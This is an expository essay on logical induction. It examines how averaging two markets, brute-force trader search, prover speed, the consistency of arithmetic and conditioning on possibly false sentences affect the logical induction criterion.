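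Q's traders have time to compute P_n(χ_n), so they can find out whether χ_n is true. The sentence is about P's prices, not Q's, so betting on it in Q's market creates no paradox. Q's price for χ_n therefore approaches a dollar when χ_n is true and zero when it is false, while P's price approaches 50 cents in both cases.

| χ_n is | Price in P | Price in Q | Average | Profitable trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
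| true | about 50 cents | about $1 | about 75 cents | buy, gaining about 25 cents |
| false | about 50 cents | about 0 | about 25 cents | sell, gaining about 25 cents |

A trader doesn't need any long computation to profit from the averaged market. It buys χ_n if the price is near 75 cents, sells if it is near 25 cents, waits until χ_n is proved or disproved in PA, and then starts again. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. An efficient trader can't tell from P's price whether χ_n is true and can't profit from Q's price, but the average price shows whether χ_n is true and still leaves a profit of about 25 cents.

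This is a problem for the idea that the criterion describes a single correct body of belief. P and Q both have every property that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors, yet for every large n, their day-n prices for χ_n differ by about 50 cents. They agree on each of these sentences once PA settles it, but by then they disagree about later ones. The right price for a sentence on a given day seems to depend on how much computation we expect of the reasoner, and someone who is unsure how much to expect can't simply choose a price in between.

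The example relies on Q being much stronger than P. It does not show whether averaging is safe when each market also withstands traders that can read the other market's prices.

Similarly, if two logical inductors have different limiting beliefs, most weighted averages of those beliefs are not the limiting beliefs of any logical inductor. There are uncountably many such averages, but only countably many computable markets and therefore only countably many limiting beliefs. This counting argument doesn't show whether the result holds for simple weights, such as one half each.

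### Traders with no time limit

Nobody could find the correct beliefs by running a market that allows every computable trader, however slow. Such a market exists as a mathematical object, but its prices are not computable. If they were, one of the traders could compute them in advance and profit from the sentences χ_n.

Even this market's prices would not be correct at once, because the criterion only rules out unlimited profits. A commenter in the discussion of *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* explained that asking for much more would be unreasonable, because a trader's program can contain facts that are hard to compute. Suppose ten traders each have a different value for the same distant digit of π written into their programs. If every value costs 10 cents, one of the ten will multiply its stake by ten. With a hundred such digits, some trader has them all right and can multiply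 its stake by 10^100, even though the market's prices were sensible and nothing distinguished that trader beforehand from those with a wrong digit.

Admitting an uncomputable trader that knew every theorem also wouldn't help much. It would have a small weight in a pool like LIA's, and its budget would limit how much it could stake before the proofs arrived, so it would push the prices towards the truth gradually, over many days.

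Removing the time limit on traders would also remove much of the uncertainty the theory was meant to describe. A trader with unlimited time can compute any digit of π on the day the market prices claims about it, so those prices would approach $0 or $1 instead of 10 cents. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about sentences that no computation can settle.

A more ambitious ideal would give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, whether or not it is provable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines such a framework, proposed by Gaifman and Snir in 1982, and shows that no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities, so no program can compute them either. The sentences with probability 1 would be exactly the true ones, so a formula for the probabilities would yield a formula for truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no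 such formula. The paper also considers a weaker framework based on what is provable, in which suitable probabilities are definable but still not computable. The limiting beliefs of a logical inductor are in much the same position, since computable prices approach them but no program can compute them to a chosen accuracy.

### Finding theories by brute force

LIA finds the good traders in any class by going through a list of all the traders in it. Garrabrant and colleagues concede, in discussing the use of old evidence, that logical inductors invent their theories "by sheer brute force". The use of old evidence is one of the four desirable properties that they leave open.

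For example, astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts slowly in a way Newton's theory can't explain. When general relativity explained the shift, the old observation counted as strong evidence for the new theory. This could never happen to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, because it would have had general relativity among its hypotheses from the beginning and would have given the theory credit as soon as the observation came in.

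LIA is a little closer to the human case, since trader k joins the pool only on day k. But the trader's place in the list determines its weight, and it earns nothing for explaining theorems that arrived before it joined. Old evidence can help only if a trader's program uses it, for example by testing many rules against all the theorems so far and betting on whichever rule fits best. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence, on the grounds that the market gets better over time at finding patterns in facts it already has.

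Rob, the critic whose post started the discussion in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, compared LIA to a bot that writes out every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. The bot will eventually produce any given book, but we wouldn't call it an author. Rob also compared two ways of solving an equation. For x² = 2, Newton's method starts from a guess of 1 and gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Trying all fractions in an arbitrary order also gets as close to the answer as we like eventually, but only Newton's method is useful.

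Rob added that if LIA stopped admitting new traders after some enormous number N, it would lose its guarantees, but no price would be affected within anyone's lifetime. One defender replied that each guarantee needs only one trader for a given pattern and a given accuracy, so it still holds to that accuracy if that trader is among the first N. The defender also suggested listing traders by the length of their programs, so that simple patterns come first. Rob agreed that a good ordering might make the method useful, but thought the usefulness would then come from the ordering and not from the criterion.

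Another commenter argued that a single efficient trader can keep a growing set of sentences consistent, search for proofs in several ways and bet on many statistical patterns, all at once. A market that withstands even a few such traders would have fairly accurate beliefs. This is a good defence of the criterion as a standard for beliefs, but it doesn't address the complaint about invention, because LIA still finds such a trader only by working through the list.

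Brute force does make the method very general. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that LIA receives only statements like "#92305 or #19666 is true" from a theorem prover, with no indication of what the numbered sentences mean. If the prover switches from arithmetic to set theory, the same algorithm learns set theory. A method that generated theories more cleverly would probably need some information about its subject.

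It would also need a way to judge a theory other than by its record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a logical inductor as placing more weight on algorithms that have done well so far, and contrasts this with estimating a quantity from arguments about it. A mathematician with a new theory can usually give reasons for believing it before it has made any successful predictions. In LIA, such reasons don't affect a new trader's weight, and the trader can gain influence only by making money.

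## Which theorems arrive, and from which axioms

The logical induction criterion is defined relative to a deductive process, so a market can be a logical inductor over one process and exploitable over another. Two processes may start from different axioms, or output the same theorems in a different order or at a different speed.

### Fast and slow provers

Garrabrant and colleagues define deductive processes so broadly that a process could even include observations. They call a process PA-complete if, over all days, it rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with PA. The usual process, which reaches proofs of n characters on day n, is PA-complete. A much slower process, which outputs a theorem on day 2^L if its shortest proof has L characters, is also PA-complete. By day 1,000,000, the fast process has reached proofs of up to a million characters, and the slow one has reached proofs of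 up to 19 characters.

Nearly all the general theorems in *Logical Induction* are stated in terms of the base theory alone. Convergence, coherence in the limit, provability induction and non-dogmatism hold for every logical inductor over a PA-complete process, whatever the speed of that process. For instance, if a calculation takes about n² steps on input n, the price on day n of its nth answer approaches 1 as n grows, even if the process doesn't confirm that answer until day 2^n or later.

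The order of the theorems can't stop prices from converging either. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule on each theorem lacks this protection. Learning that A implies B tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. If A and B start out independent at one half each, this rules out one of four equally likely cases, so A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. Someone who chooses which theorems to show can push a sentence's probability down by showing what it implies, then up again by showing what implies it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation.

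A hostile program could choose each theorem after reading LIA's latest prices, because LIA computes the prices for day n from the theorems output by that day. The resulting list would still be a computable deductive process, so LIA's prices would still converge.

### How speed changes exploitation

Under the slow process, more worlds stay plausible for longer. This raises both the most a trader might have gained and the most it might have lost, so a trader can exploit a market relative to one process but not the other.

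Let ψ_n be the sentence "1 + 1 + … + 1 = 0", with the number of ones growing in proportion to n but slowly enough that PA can refute ψ_n in n characters. Suppose we take a logical inductor over the fast process and change its price for ψ_n on day n to 0. This change is harmless relative to the fast process because ψ_n is already false in every plausible world, so nobody gains or loses by trading it at 0.

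A trader can exploit the altered market relative to the slow process by taking one free share of ψ_n every day. By day 1,000,000, the slow process has output nothing about most of these sums, because they are too long to appear in a 19-character proof. Nearly all of the trader's million shares are therefore worth a dollar each in some plausible world. The trader's possible gains grow forever and it risks nothing, even though every share will eventually turn out to be worthless.

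True sums can have the opposite effect. Let τ_n be a true sum whose shortest proof has n characters, and suppose a market prices it at 1 − 1/n dollars from day n until the process settles it. Under the fast process, each proof arrives on the day of the purchase, so a trader that buys one share of τ_n on each day n from day 2 earns 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … dollars, which grows without limit. Under the slow process, the same trader soon holds thousands of unsettled shares and could lose thousands of dollars. If it waits for each proof before buying again, it buys on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, and earns about 81 cents in total.

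The prover's speed can therefore affect the prices on any given day. In the limit, both processes lead to the same prices for everything that PA proves or refutes. Neither determines the prices of undecidable sentences, since the limiting beliefs of logical inductors can come arbitrarily close to any coherent assignment.

A faster prover can leave even those limits unchanged. Garrabrant's *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* describes a sparse market that keeps only the original market's prices for days 4, 16, 256 and so on. This sparse market is a logical inductor over a much faster process, and it has exactly the same limiting beliefs as the original.

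### The consistency of arithmetic

The choice of axioms matters more. The sentence "PA is consistent" means that no proof from PA's axioms ends in a contradiction. Let Con_n be the weaker claim that no proof from those axioms with 2^n characters or fewer ends in a contradiction.

PA proves each Con_n, because a finite search through all strings of that length settles it. The search is hopeless in practice, since 20 symbols give about 10^130 strings of 100 characters. But a program can write down Con_n quickly, so by provability induction the price of Con_n on day n approaches 1. The same is true if we replace 2^n with any other computable function, however fast it grows.

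But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if consistent, does not prove the general statement "PA is consistent". If PA proves only truths about the whole numbers, it doesn't refute the statement either. Non-dogmatism then implies that the limiting belief in the statement is strictly between 0 and 1.

The remaining doubt comes from non-standard numbers. Some structures satisfy every axiom of PA but contain extra elements larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an extra element encodes a "proof" of a contradiction, so "PA is consistent" is false there, although every Con_n is true. No theorem of PA rules these structures out. Traders can't avoid the problem by betting only on claims about ordinary numbers, because no formula of arithmetic separates the ordinary numbers from the extra ones in such a structure.

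Suppose the limiting belief in PA's consistency is 0.9. The market then assigns probability 0.1 to the existence of a contradiction, but probability 0 to a contradiction of any particular length.

It's not clear how much this matters in practice, because the theory barely constrains how large the doubt must be. The limiting belief need only stay at least C·2^(−κ) away from 0 and 1, where C is a constant and κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. For a program of 1,000 bits, 2^(−κ) is about 10^(−301). Unless C is enormous, limiting beliefs of 0.999999 and 0.001 in PA's consistency would both satisfy this bound.

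A stronger base theory can remove the doubt about PA's consistency. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that PA is consistent, so a logical inductor over ZFC gives that sentence a limiting belief of 1. The same doubt then applies to the consistency of ZFC.

Adding a false axiom can also remove the uncertainty about whether PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory. A logical inductor over this theory becomes certain that PA proves a contradiction, while its day-n price for Con_n still approaches 1. No efficient trader can exploit these prices. The criterion tests how well prices anticipate the consequences of the axioms, not whether the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers.

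If the axioms are inconsistent, every market is a logical inductor. Once the deductive process outputs a contradiction, no world is plausible, and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards exploitation. Before then, a trader can make only a finite amount, which isn't enough to exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues assume a consistent base theory when they prove their theorems.

### Why not simply believe true universal statements?

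We could try to fix the problem with PA's consistency by requiring that belief in a universal statement approach certainty as its instances are confirmed. Haim Gaifman proposed such a condition in 1964. It makes the probability of "some x has property F" equal to the limit of the probabilities of "at least one of 0, 1, …, n has property F". Each finite search for a contradiction in PA finds none, so "PA is inconsistent" would get probability 0.

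Mercier and colleagues prove that this condition is far too strong for a computable method. A coherent assignment over PA that satisfies it must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof starts with claims that some number passes a test a program can carry out. If such a claim is true, PA proves it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA refutes every finite version, so the limit is 0. The corresponding universal claims follow by negation, and the argument then extends to sentences with more and more alternations of "for every" and "there is". Since no formula defines arithmetical truth, no program can produce prices that converge to these probabilities.

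A more modest requirement would cover only Π1 sentences, which have the form "every x passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. This is easy to meet on its own, because a program can price each such sentence at 1 until it finds a counterexample and at 0 from then on. The difficulty arises with Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test". An example is "this program halts on every input".

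If a computable method's probabilities converge and meet some plausible coherence conditions, and every true Π1 sentence gets a limiting probability of 1, then some short, true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up this result after a workshop in 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced it.

A sentence about its own price can illustrate the problem. Let θ be the sentence "for every k there is a day n after day k on which P_n(θ) < 1/k". θ is Π2 because a program can compute the prices.

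- Suppose θ is false. Then for some k, the price of θ is at least 1/k on every day after day k. Call that statement ρ_k. It is a true Π1 sentence, so it gets a limiting probability of 1. It also implies that θ is false, so by coherence the price of θ goes to 0. But ρ_k is true, and it keeps the price at 1/k or above, which is a contradiction.
- So θ is true. Its price therefore falls below 1/k on some day after day k, for every k, and since the price converges, it converges to 0.

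The method ends up certain that a true sentence is false. A logical inductor over PA avoids this because its limiting prices for some true Π1 sentences stay below 1. If θ were true, its limiting price would be 0, but non-dogmatism forbids that for a sentence PA doesn't refute. So for a logical inductor, θ is false but has a positive limiting price, and some ρ_k is a true Π1 sentence with a limiting price below 1.

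Every computable method has this trade-off, not just logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and others that keeps Gaifman's property, but no program can even approximate its probabilities. Permanent doubt about a true universal statement seems less bad than certainty in a falsehood, especially if the doubt is slight.

### The limit is not a logical inductor

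The limiting beliefs P_∞ are coherent and certain of every theorem, but a market in the strict sense can't meet the criterion by using them from day 1, because P_∞ isn't computable. Mercier and colleagues show that no program can even produce lower bounds that rise to the limiting probability of every sentence. If one could, its lower bounds for "not φ" would give upper bounds for φ, and the two together would let a program compute every probability to any accuracy.

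Even if we were given the prices, they would fail the logical induction criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), by the forum author Diffractor, shows that any prices that never change fail it.

Suppose the axioms imply nothing about an endless string of bits. For each length m, exactly one of the 2^m sentences of the form "the string begins with 0110…" is true, so their prices must add up to $1, or a trader could profit from the discrepancy every day. If we start with the first bit whose sentence is cheaper, and always add the next bit that gives the cheaper sentence, we reach a sentence about the first m bits that costs at most 2^(−m) dollars.

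A trader can go through all these sentences in order of length, one a day. Each day it sells the previous day's shares for what it paid, since prices never change. It then buys 2^m/max(1, 2^m·p) shares of the next sentence, where p is that sentence's price. The number of shares is continuous in p, and the purchase never costs more than a dollar.

| Length m | Days spent on this length | Price of the cheap sentence, at most | Best possible net worth, at least |
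|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 50 cents | $1 |
| 10 | 1,023 to 2,046 | 0.1 cents | $1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 to 2,097,150 | 0.0001 cents | $1,048,575 |

The trader never risks more than a dollar, and its best possible net worth has no upper bound, so it exploits the market. In PA, undecidable sentences can replace the bits. Diffractor built these sentences from statements about consistency, but a commenter pointed out that some combinations of those statements are impossible and suggested a tree of self-referential sentences instead.

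The result is awkward because it means that the limiting beliefs of logical inductors fail the criterion. Diffractor separated the proofs about logical inductors into two groups. In one, a trader profits in every plausible world, as when it finds inconsistent prices. In the other, it profits in some plausible world because a sentence is priced too low, and Diffractor suspected that this second kind of profit makes the criterion too strict. The bit string on which the trader gets rich has no finite description. If a program could print it, the prices of its opening segments would all stay above some positive number in a logical inductor's limiting beliefs.

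Diffractor suggested two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation:

- The worlds in which a trader's wealth is unbounded must together have positive probability under some suitable measure.
- The trader's wealth must actually go to infinity in some world. In the example, it is down a dollar most of the time and only occasionally shoots up.

The same commenter argued that constant prices would still fail with the second change. A trader could spend 50 cents on φ_1, 25 cents on "φ_1 and φ_2", and so on, choosing the sentences so that the nth combination costs at most 2^(−n) dollars. It would get at least one share each time, and if all the sentences were true, its wealth would grow forever without falling back. With constant prices, the trader could find suitable sentences by trial, because if a combination turned out too expensive, it could resell it for what it had paid. The commenter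 gave only a sketch but expected the details to be routine.

Abram Demski has since described a weaker criterion that some constant prices do satisfy. Roughly, a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes money, and accumulating shares that pay out in less and less probable worlds doesn't count. The trader with free shares of false sums would presumably not be an exploiter by that standard. Demski also recalled a proof, mostly Eisenstat's work, that a rule for turning theorems into prices meets the original criterion if it meets the weaker one whichever deductive process supplies the theorems.

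Constant prices cannot satisfy any sensible criterion on every process. If the price of φ stays at 30 cents after a process has output "not φ", a trader can sell φ every day at a guaranteed profit. The limit P_∞ works only for a process whose results it already contains, whereas LIA is a single algorithm that works for every process. Demski thinks the 2016 paper should have included this universality in its definition, since it makes logical induction interesting.

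This is a good answer if the theorem holds. The weaker criterion would admit P_∞ without admitting any new general-purpose methods, and the puzzle would have little bearing on algorithms like LIA. But the proof is unpublished, and Demski stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. If the commenter's sketch is right, the weaker criterion must also differ from Diffractor's second suggestion, but Demski described it only informally and didn't explain how it differs.

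### Choosing what to prove

A logical inductor cannot direct its deductive process toward the theorems relevant to a decision. Suppose a decision depends on the output of a program that runs in one second, and the proof of that output has 10,000 characters. The usual deductive process reaches it on day 10,000, along with every other theorem that has a proof of that length. With a 20-symbol alphabet, a search through all strings of that length would have to check about 10^13,010 strings.

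This is the open problem of decision rationality, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Leonard Savage in 1967. A reasoner that solved it would also stop working on a question once the right choice was clear.

The standard calculation for a single decision is simple. Suppose a gamble pays $100 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, declining it pays a certain $40, and the probability of φ is 0.3. The gamble is worth $30 on average, so we should take the $40. If we could learn the truth about φ first, we would gamble only when φ was true, and expect 0.3·100 + 0.7·40 = $58, so settling φ is worth up to $18. With a logical inductor, the 0.3 would be the price on one particular day, for which the theory gives no guarantee. A full account would also have to include the effort spent deciding which question to work on.

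The theory does allow an agent to request computations. A deductive process could run the requested computations on odd days and list theorems as usual on even days. It would still be PA-complete, and LIA would still meet the criterion even if the requests depended on its prices. An agent could then get the output of the program in the example on the next odd day. But LIA would also meet the criterion if the agent requested only useless computations, so the criterion doesn't help determine what to request.

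Hobson (2023), in *What happens with logical induction when*, asked about replacing the theorem prover with programs that trade in the market with unlimited money. A program that bought every sentence it had proved, with no limit on its spending, would force the price of each one up to a dollar. Mark Xu guessed in reply that this would more or less work. Since trades must vary continuously with prices, the scheme would need an infinite family of programs with growing budgets. If the axioms were inconsistent, one program might buy a sentence without limit while another sold it, and no price would stop the trading.

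Because the provers are inside the market, they could in principle look at prices before choosing what to prove next. Xu's reply doesn't specify how they should choose. Ordinary traders would be a poor guide, because they can profit from any wrong price, whether or not anyone needs to know the answer.

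## Conditional probabilities as ratios of prices

A logical inductor takes on a new axiom if its deductive process outputs one. We can also leave the process alone and ask what the existing prices imply if some sentence ψ is true. In probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same ratio, with a cap:

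- P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), if P_n(φ and ψ) < P_n(ψ)
- P_n(φ | ψ) = 1 otherwise

The cap is needed because a market may take a while to stop pricing "φ and ψ" above ψ. In the paper's example, on day 17 the market prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. The plain ratio would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ, and the definition reduces this to 100%. The capped probabilities can still be incoherent. If the market prices "not φ, and ψ" at half a cent on the same day, then "not φ" is 50% likely given ψ, and the conditional probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 150%.

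The second line also covers conditions with a price of 0. Given such a condition, every sentence and its negation both have probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this convention nonstandard but convenient, and suggest that the principle that everything follows from a contradiction could justify it. LIA gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences each day, so the convention applies to every other condition that day.

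### A bet that is void if ψ is false

The ratio is also the fair price of a conditional bet. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 5 cents and ψ costs 20 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells c = 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 shares of ψ. The sale brings in 5 cents, which covers the purchase, so the trader pays nothing overall.

| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | 0.25 shares of ψ, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
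| ψ true, φ true | +$1 | −$0.25 | +$0.75 |
| ψ true, φ false | 0 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| ψ false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This bundle is a conditional contract, equivalent to buying φ for 25 cents and getting the money back if ψ is false. A trader who thinks 25% is too low can buy the contract without an opinion about ψ, and one who thinks it is too high can make the opposite trades. From the first day, a conjunction is true in a plausible world exactly when both its parts are, so the table covers every case even while the prices are still badly inconsistent.

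### Closure under conditioning

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a market is a logical inductor over Γ, its conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor over Γ together with ψ. The conditional prices therefore have every property that all logical inductors share. They converge to coherent limits, and provability induction applies to whatever follows from Γ and ψ together.

The theorem also covers an efficiently computable list of conditions ψ_1, ψ_2, …. If we condition on the conjunction of the first n on day n, the result is a logical inductor over Γ with the whole list added. We could therefore start with a market over the empty theory and get a logical inductor for PA by conditioning on PA's axioms.

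PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property of numbers expressible in its language. If the market treated the axioms as independent and gave each a probability of one half, the first 20 together would have a probability of about one in a million, and the whole list would have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger form of non-dogmatism. If a program can enumerate a list of sentences and the list is consistent with Γ, then there is a fixed ε > 0 such that the limiting belief in the first n sentences together is at least ε for every n.

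The universal semimeasure, Solomonoff's ideal predictor, can't do this. The probability it assigns to the first n axioms of PA must fall to 0 as n grows, because otherwise a random process could produce a complete and consistent extension of PA with positive probability, which is impossible. Conditioning it on one more axiom each day may therefore give meaningless results.

One of the best results in the theory is that conditional prices meet the same criterion as the original ones, and a single market can be used for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list. However, the definition allows absurd conditional prices on any particular day.

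### How the proof works

The proof supposes that a trader could exploit the conditional prices, and constructs an imitator who trades at the original prices. Whenever the trader buys a share of φ, the imitator buys a conditional contract on φ. The contract gains or loses the same amount as the share in worlds where the conditions are true, and is worth nothing in other worlds. The imitator would then exploit the original market, which is impossible.

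The imitator computes its orders by dividing by the price of the condition, but a trader's formula may divide only by numbers bounded away from 0. The stronger non-dogmatism theorem implies that the condition's price is below some fixed positive ε on only finitely many days. Changing the prices on those days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so the proof replaces those prices and has the imitator divide by the price or ε, whichever is larger.

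The cap causes another difficulty when the plain ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 12, for example, the first trader pays a dollar for a share of φ, while the imitator would pay the equivalent of twelve. The imitator stops buying in such cases and gives up no profit, since nobody can profit from a share that costs a dollar. Its orders must be continuous, so it tapers off its buying as the ratio passes 1. This costs it at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and at most a dollar in total.

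The imitator's losses must also stay bounded in worlds where a condition fails. In a world where ψ_1 and ψ_2 are true and ψ_3 is false, the imitator's holdings follow the first trader's for two days, and nothing it buys from day 3 on has any value or cost. Its loss is at most a dollar more than the first trader could have lost by day 2.

### What the theorem leaves open

Like the others, this theorem is about the long run. The proof shows only that a suitable ε exists and gives no bound on how many days pass before the price of ψ stays above ε. The proof also doesn't show that the conditional prices match those the market would have reached if its deductive process had output ψ.

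For a condition that contradicts Γ, the theorem holds trivially, because every market is a logical inductor over an inconsistent theory. For an undecidable condition, the theorem is useful for both the condition and its negation. The permanent doubt about PA's consistency, which looked like a defect earlier, allows us to condition on "PA is inconsistent" as well as on "PA is consistent". If the limiting belief in "PA is inconsistent" were 0, the limiting ratio would be 0/0.

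### Unlikely conditions

The theorem does not specify how learning slows down when the condition has a low probability. This matters when constructing a PA inductor from the empty theory, because the joint probability of PA's axioms is only guaranteed to be positive. If it is 10^(−300), a change of ten percentage points in a conditional probability corresponds to a change of 10^(−301) dollars in the price of a conjunction.

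Because so little money is involved, a trader can keep a conditional probability wrong very cheaply. Suppose Γ proves, for each n, that φ_n is false if ψ is true, so the correct probability of φ_n given ψ is 0. A trader with a budget of one dollar holds it at 75% by repeatedly buying "φ_n and ψ" at three quarters of the price of ψ.

| Price of ψ | Price of "φ_n and ψ" | Shares the stubborn trader can buy |
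|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15 cents | 6 |
| 0.1 cents | 0.075 cents | 1,333 |
| 0.0001 cents | 0.000075 cents | about 1.3 million |

An opponent can sell conditional contracts at 75%. It gains 75 cents per contract in worlds where ψ is true and φ_n is false, but until the proof about φ_n arrives, it could also lose 25 cents on each. A budget of one dollar therefore covers four open contracts, whatever the price of ψ. If proofs are slow, the opponent spends most of its time waiting, and the stubborn trader can maintain its error at almost no cost. The opponent's winnings also exist only in worlds where ψ is true, so it can use them only to back more bets of the same kind.

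The opponent still wins in the end. When it sells a contract, it also buys three quarters of a share of ψ. Where ψ is true, most of its gain comes from whoever sold it those shares, and those sellers have limited budgets too. LIA caps the profits of trader k with budget b at 3·2^(k+b) dollars, including in worlds where ψ is true. So a lower price for ψ does not by itself increase the number of contracts a given trader can win before the error stops.

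But the trader's number k matters a great deal. A trader that specializes in bets that depend on ψ needs a program that specifies ψ and a suitable ε, which puts it later in the list. If it is trader 40 instead of trader 20, its ceiling is about a million times higher. Unlikely conditions also tend to be complicated, because the lower bound on the limiting belief in an unrefuted sentence is higher for simpler sentences. So learning is probably slower under unlikely conditions, though no theorem establishes how much slower.

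### Conditioning on the consistency of arithmetic

"PA is consistent" is a natural condition to try, since it is true and PA can't prove it. In a related forum post, *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked for a logical inductor over PA whose expectation of its own limiting beliefs approaches its current prices, and for which PA can prove that those limits exist. A market's expectation of an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 is an average calculated from its prices for claims such as "the quantity is above 0.3".

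One of his examples shows why this is difficult. He adds a clause to LIA that sets all prices to 0 forever if anyone finds a contradiction in PA. The clause never takes effect, but it lets PA prove that the prices converge whether or not PA is consistent. The price of "1 + 1 = 2" approaches a dollar, but if the limiting belief in PA's consistency is 0.9, the market's expectation of that sentence's limiting price approaches only 90 cents. Given that PA is consistent, the expectation rises to a dollar, so here the condition does change what the market believes about its limit.

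A commenter on Garrabrant's post argued that conditioning on PA's consistency makes no difference to the market's beliefs about prices on a definite future day. Let f(n) be a later day that a program can compute from n. The commenter claimed that the market's expectation on day n of φ's price on day f(n), given PA's consistency, approaches the current price P_n(φ). The commenter reasoned that conditioning on a true sentence should only improve the estimate, and that traders would already have exploited any improvement.

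The proof in the comment uses the limiting price. Given consistency, the price on day f(n) should be close to the limiting price, which should be close to today's price. The market is already nearly certain of today's price, so the condition adds no information about it. This last step is sound because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn their own current prices, and a condition whose price stays above some positive number can't significantly change a belief that is nearly certain.

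The steps through the limit are not justified. PA plus its consistency statement proves that the price of φ eventually converges. It doesn't follow that this theory proves, for any particular day, that the price is already within a cent of its limit, since that would require ruling out every later movement. The same commenter used a similar step in another comment on the post, then withdrew it as false.

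We can reach the conclusion without mentioning the limit. Let σ_n be the sentence "the prices of φ on days n and f(n) differ by less than a cent". Because prices converge, σ_n is true for all large n. PA then proves it, because a finite computation can check it. By provability induction, the price of σ_n on day n approaches 1, and by closure under conditioning, so does its conditional price. The conditional expectation of φ's price on day f(n) is therefore eventually within about a cent of its price on day n, and the same argument works for any smaller margin.

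That settles the claim for one fixed sentence, whose price eventually barely changes. The commenter concluded more broadly that the consistency of PA is irrelevant to probabilities at any computable time. To test this, we need a sequence of sentences that are still uncertain on day n, such as claims about distant digits of π or about the prices of those claims on day f(n).

Let θ_1, θ_2, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that PA proves or refutes. Suppose that on infinitely many days the market gives θ_n a probability of 70% conditional on PA being consistent and 50% conditional on PA being inconsistent. One trader bets on θ_n with contracts that are void if PA is consistent. Another bets against θ_n with contracts that are void if PA is inconsistent. Each starts with a dollar, trades 0.1 contracts for each dollar it has, and waits until the sentence it bet on is proved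 or refuted before betting again.

| θ_n is | Capital of the trader betting on θ_n | Capital of the trader betting against θ_n | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | × 1.05 | × 0.97 | × 1.0185 |
| false | × 0.95 | × 1.07 | × 1.0165 |

We count each trader's capital in worlds where its bets are not void, and PA never rules out either kind of world. The product of the two capitals grows by at least 1.6% a round whatever the answers are, so at least one of them is unbounded. Neither can fall below zero, so the trader with unbounded capital exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. The same argument works for a gap of any fixed size, once the orders are smoothed to make them continuous. The commenter's conclusion therefore holds in the long run. Conditioning on PA's consistency can change beliefs about limits and other undecidable questions, but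 its effect on questions that a computation can settle tends to zero.

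## Asking what would follow from a falsehood

Closure under conditioning guarantees nothing useful when the base theory refutes the condition. But people regularly ask what would follow from such a condition, often before they know it is refutable. Philosophers use the word "counterpossible" for a question about what would hold if a logically false statement were true.

Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem as an example. It states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of cubic equation. A counterexample would give an elliptic curve without a property called modularity. The theorem was proved by 1994, so assuming it is false now leads to a contradiction, from which anything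 follows, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues find the answer about elliptic curves more reasonable. Mathematicians also rely on answers of that kind when they try to refute a conjecture by working out what would follow if it were true.

### Before and after the refutation

Let F be "Fermat's last theorem is false" and E be "some elliptic curve is not modular". Until the deductive process rules out F, the market's beliefs have to allow for it. Garrabrant and colleagues think these beliefs are likely to be reasonable if the proof takes a long time to arrive, but they have no theorem showing this. The limiting probability of F is 0, so the probability of E given F is a ratio of two prices that both go to 0.

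Suppose the market prices F at 2 cents and "F and E" at 0.1 cents, which makes E only 5% likely given F. A trader who knows that 5% is too low can buy conditional contracts on E for 5 cents. Each contract gains 95 cents in worlds where F and E are both true, but those worlds stop being plausible once Fermat's theorem is proved. F is undecided for only finitely many days, and the logical induction criterion allows any prices over a finite period.

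The price of F might stay above 0 on every day, even after F is refuted. We could then try to define the conditional probability as the limit of the daily ratio.

The ratio of the price of "E and F" to the price of F probably can't tell us what would follow from F once F has been refuted. The price of F would have to stay positive but be extraordinarily small. If it were 2^(−n) dollars on day n, a trader could sell 2^n shares every day after the refutation and collect a dollar each time at no risk, since writing down 2^n takes only about n steps. Smaller positive prices might be possible, but then nothing constrains the ratio. A contract on E given F costs nothing to enter and never pays anything once F is false in every plausible world, so the ratio could alternate between 0 and 1 forever without any trader making money from these contracts. If the price of F reaches 0, *Logical Induction*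 defines the probability of every sentence given F as 1.

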